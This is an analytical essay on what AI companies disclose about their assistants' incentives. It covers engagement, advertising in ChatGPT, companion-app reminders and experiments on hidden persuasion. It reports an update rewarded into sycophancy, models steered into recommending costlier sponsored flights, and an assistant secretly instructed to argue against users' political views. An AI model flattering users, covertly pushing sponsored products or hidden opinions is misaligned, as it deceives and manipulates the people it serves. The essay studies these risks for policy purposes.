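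These statements are compatible with an incentive to increase engagement, which can mean more frequent use as well as longer use. In Irvine and colleagues' tests at Chai, rewarding replies that users did not ask to replace raised retention far more than it lengthened chats. A company could truthfully deny that it optimizes for time spent while training its assistant to bring people back. OpenAI does not say whether return visits affect ChatGPT's training or only its business decisions.

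In January 2026, Anthropic published a long constitution for its assistant Claude, in which it asks Claude not to flatter people or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their real interest. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so it is more closely tied to the training objective than an ordinary blog post would be. But it describes the character Anthropic wants, and the company concedes in it that training may not fully produce that character.

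An assistant's published rules can differ from what its training rewards. OpenAI's rules discouraged sycophancy, but part of the reward used to train its April 2025 update favored it, and the company withdrew the update. In a statement that August, OpenAI acknowledged that the update had made the model "too agreeable". It said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It did not say how much weight users' approval now has, so readers can't tell whether the reward has moved closer to the stated aim, or by how much.

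Even an accurate statement of what an assistant is optimized for helps only the people who read it. Companies publish these statements on their websites, and someone who opens ChatGPT to ask about a rash doesn't see them.

ChatGPT interrupts long sessions with a pop-up suggesting a break. The version in OpenAI's illustration had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". It doesn't disclose what OpenAI gains if people continue.

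### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising is the incentive that companies disclose most openly. OpenAI began showing advertisements to some American users on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid tiers in February 2026. By the end of August, its advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, and the program now covers 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares official policies as of May, when Google's advertisements could appear above, below and, in some countries, within its AI-written search summaries, while Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements.

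In ChatGPT, an advertisement appears below the answer in a separate box labeled as sponsored, which discloses the incentive behind it. One sample in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) also includes a note that advertisements do not influence the answers. If the note is true, users can save their suspicion for the advertisement. If it stopped being true, it would make users more likely to trust answers that advertisements had influenced, in the same way that warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones more believable.

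EconoTimes reports that OpenAI selects advertisements with a system separate from the one that writes replies. This supports the note for any single answer, but doesn't settle whether advertising could affect later training. If some styles of answer led to more shopping questions, a company would have a reason to favor them, even with no advertiser involved in any reply. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this.

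The bookshop experiment of Salvi and colleagues suggests that the present advertising format has a fairly mild effect, because sponsorship had a large effect there only when the chatbot itself argued for the sponsored book. But OpenAI has said that users may soon be able to ask an advertisement questions before buying. Such an advertisement would be closer to the chatbot that argued for the book, and labels and a warning did little to reduce that chatbot's influence.

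The aims of the advertising system are changing too. OpenAI says in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* that advertisers can now measure actions people take after engaging with an ad, such as purchases, and that the company wants to build "optimization systems that are accountable to real outcomes". A "Sponsored" label looks the same whether the company selected the ad for its relevance or for how likely it was to produce a sale.

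ChatGPT users cannot easily tell why they are seeing an advertisement, because the selection method varies and the advertising rules keep changing. At launch, OpenAI matched advertisements to the current conversation, past chats and earlier responses to advertisements. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, wrote that advertisements were selected using the current conversation and not past chats. Both descriptions can be right, because OpenAI says in *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads* that the use of wider context depends on the country and the user's settings. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that the rules on what may be advertised had changed four times between March and August, when OpenAI began allowing some health and finance advertisements.

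### Who could check these statements

Advertisers can't confirm that answers are independent of advertising. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S.* reports that every decision about where an ad appears runs through OpenAI's own system, and that advertisers receive totals instead of conversations.

Outside researchers can do more because they can test an assistant's answers. They could ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without advertising and count how often the assistant recommends an advertiser's product to each. Differences between the models on free and paid plans would complicate the comparison, but a large bias should still show.

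*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes Wu and colleagues' experiment on hidden sponsorship, in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative when their instructions gently steered them. The paper, a follow-up to that experiment, found that when users asked for a table, in a prompt of about thirty tokens, sponsored recommendations fell by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models and disappeared in two OpenAI models. A table may work because it makes the model set out the prices side by side. The researchers wrote the models' instructions themselves, so these results show what a company could make a model do but give no evidence that any company does it.

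Training objectives are harder to check from outside. A tester who finds that an assistant flatters people can't tell whether the company rewarded flattery, failed to notice it, or tried to remove it and failed. Finding out requires access to the reward and the training records, which employees have and the AI Office can request in part. If a law required companies to tell users their training objective, users would have to take the notice on trust unless an inspector with that access checked it.

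### Whether people notice

Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial knew they were talking to an AI, even without a notice. There is much less evidence on whether people know what an assistant is trained to optimize or what its maker earns from their use. None of the studies here asked a representative group of users about either.

The best evidence on sponsorship is still the small trial by Tang and colleagues, in which about half of participants missed the "Sponsored" link. OpenAI has far better data but has published little of it. In March 2026 it reported that users dismissed few ads and that the ads had not affected its measures of users' trust. The marketing agency Noble Studios later relayed a claim by David Dugan of OpenAI that the share of people dismissing an ad had halved since launch.

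Dugan offered this as a sign of success, and better-matched advertisements could explain it. So could habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. A user who no longer looks at the box below the answer won't bother to close it. Stable trust is ambiguous too, since advertisements that people overlook, or mistake for part of the answer, wouldn't lower it. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by asking a random sample of users, just after a chat, whether they had seen anything sponsored.

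Studies of other software give reasons to expect that users will neglect disclosures and tune out those they see repeatedly. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking over five days and found that people paid less attention to a computer security warning each time they saw it, though their attention partly recovered overnight. In their three-week field experiment with phones, people also heeded repeated warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller when the warning's appearance kept changing.

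Security warnings are a better comparison for a short banner than license agreements, which take effort to open. But security warnings interrupt a task and require a decision, while a banner above a chat window does neither. Users might therefore habituate to a banner faster, but nobody has followed users of an assistant for long enough to find out.

### Reminders in companion apps

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that repeatedly telling users their companion chatbot is not human may also distress those who rely on it most. An isolated person may already know that she is talking to software, and being reminded that her one source of support isn't a person could make her feel more alone. They also argue that knowing a chatbot isn't human doesn't prevent attachment. Some people confide in it because, not being human, it can't judge them or gossip.

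Their evidence is indirect. It includes an earlier study, by Laestadius, Campos-Castillo and colleagues, of what users of the companion app Replika wrote on a Reddit forum. Some had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot they knew was artificial, and described it as a source of both comfort and distress. People who post about such experiences aren't typical users, and the study didn't randomly assign anyone to receive reminders. The prediction is plausible but still needs to be tested.

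Supporters of reminders can answer that the laws are also meant for children, who may not understand what a chatbot is, and for adults who may start to believe during a long conversation that it is conscious. California's reminder also suggests taking a break, which could help even if telling users that the chatbot isn't human does nothing. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the identity disclosure had no detectable effect, even on how understood and cared for people felt. This mildly eases the concern that reminders do harm, but it also gives little reason to expect a benefit. However, participants had only one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

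New York requires companion apps to give adult users regular reminders, while California requires a notice to adults only if they might be misled. Researchers could compare loneliness and app use in the two states before and after New York's law took effect, unless operators showed the same reminders everywhere. An operator could run a better test by varying the reminders at random.

A reminder that an AI companion isn't human also leaves out the company's incentive to keep users chatting. Users might react quite differently to the statement "We earn more if you keep chatting", but neither state requires it and no trial has tested it.

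### How much hidden persuasion there is to prevent

The value of a notice depends on how much influence it could remove. Most estimates of a chatbot's influence come from experiments that pay people to discuss a chosen topic with it. Simon argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that these experiments skip the harder step of getting people's attention. Tadepalli sees no evidence in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that such persuasion is working outside experiments, though successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect.

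A week after Tadepalli's post, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) reported a field experiment on this gap in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 and had registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks and paid them all to hold at least ten conversations a week.

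In the covert group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The instructions told it to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the topic fitted naturally. The other two groups used the assistant without these instructions. At the end, participants in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

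| | Covert mentions over eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the chatbot's side, in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income, in percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |
| Words about basic income in a typical conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no significant effect. Velez and colleagues attribute this partly to the assistant having few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the app.

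But rarity explains only part of the difference. Among people who heard the assigned argument at least once because of the instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations. The overt conversation's effect was about ten times the covert argument's effect overall, and about five times its effect among the people it reached. People whose earlier chats had suggested more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Passing remarks in chats about other subjects seem to persuade only weakly, even when they are frequent.

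A secondary experiment shows that covert persuasion can work better when the conversation is about the topic itself. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which was instructed to present social media either favorably or in a balanced way. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those for basic income because the topic and the comparison group were different.

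This suggests that notices could reduce influence most where users raise the subject themselves. Few users raise politics, and 0.7% of conversations on the researchers' platform concerned the coming midterm elections. But a person who asks which laptop to buy, or whether she was right to shout at her sister, immediately gives the assistant the kind of opening that the covert assistant had to wait for. We can infer little about sponsored advice, flattery or over-reliance from the results on basic income.

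A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), and Velez and colleagues note that even an effect this small could decide a close election. They expect smaller effects on more polarized issues, but they did not try retraining a model to be more persuasive, as a company could.

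Users seem to have noticed the persuasion to some extent. Those in the covert group agreed slightly more strongly that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). They were also less inclined to recommend it or keep using it, each by about 0.14 points. But they trusted it no less and sent about as many messages as the others. Velez and colleagues see a commercial risk for any company that tries covert persuasion. The differences are small enough that most users may have noticed nothing.

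The experiment compares covert with overt persuasion, but it doesn't test disclosure. "Overt" means that the chatbot argued openly and at length, and nobody told those participants what its instructions were. The two groups differed in how much argument they heard, so the difference between them can't show whether secrecy weakens persuasion, whether openness strengthens it, or what a notice would do.

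When they joined the study, all participants agreed that they might encounter persuasive information. This was a weak general warning, and its effect can't be estimated because all three groups received it. If it reduced persuasion, the assistant's influence on unwarned users would be somewhat larger than the study measured. But participants typically joined weeks before the covert instructions began, and many may have forgotten the warning by then.

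The experiment does show a practical problem with notices. A banner stating that the assistant opposes basic income would have been irrelevant in about 29 of every 30 conversations, giving users plenty of time to get used to it. A notice that appeared only beside each covert argument would avoid this. Researchers could test both by adding two groups to the same design, one for each kind of notice. But the covert effect was only 0.034 standard deviations, so even its complete removal would be hard to detect in a study of this size. Researchers would do better to start with topics that users bring up themselves.
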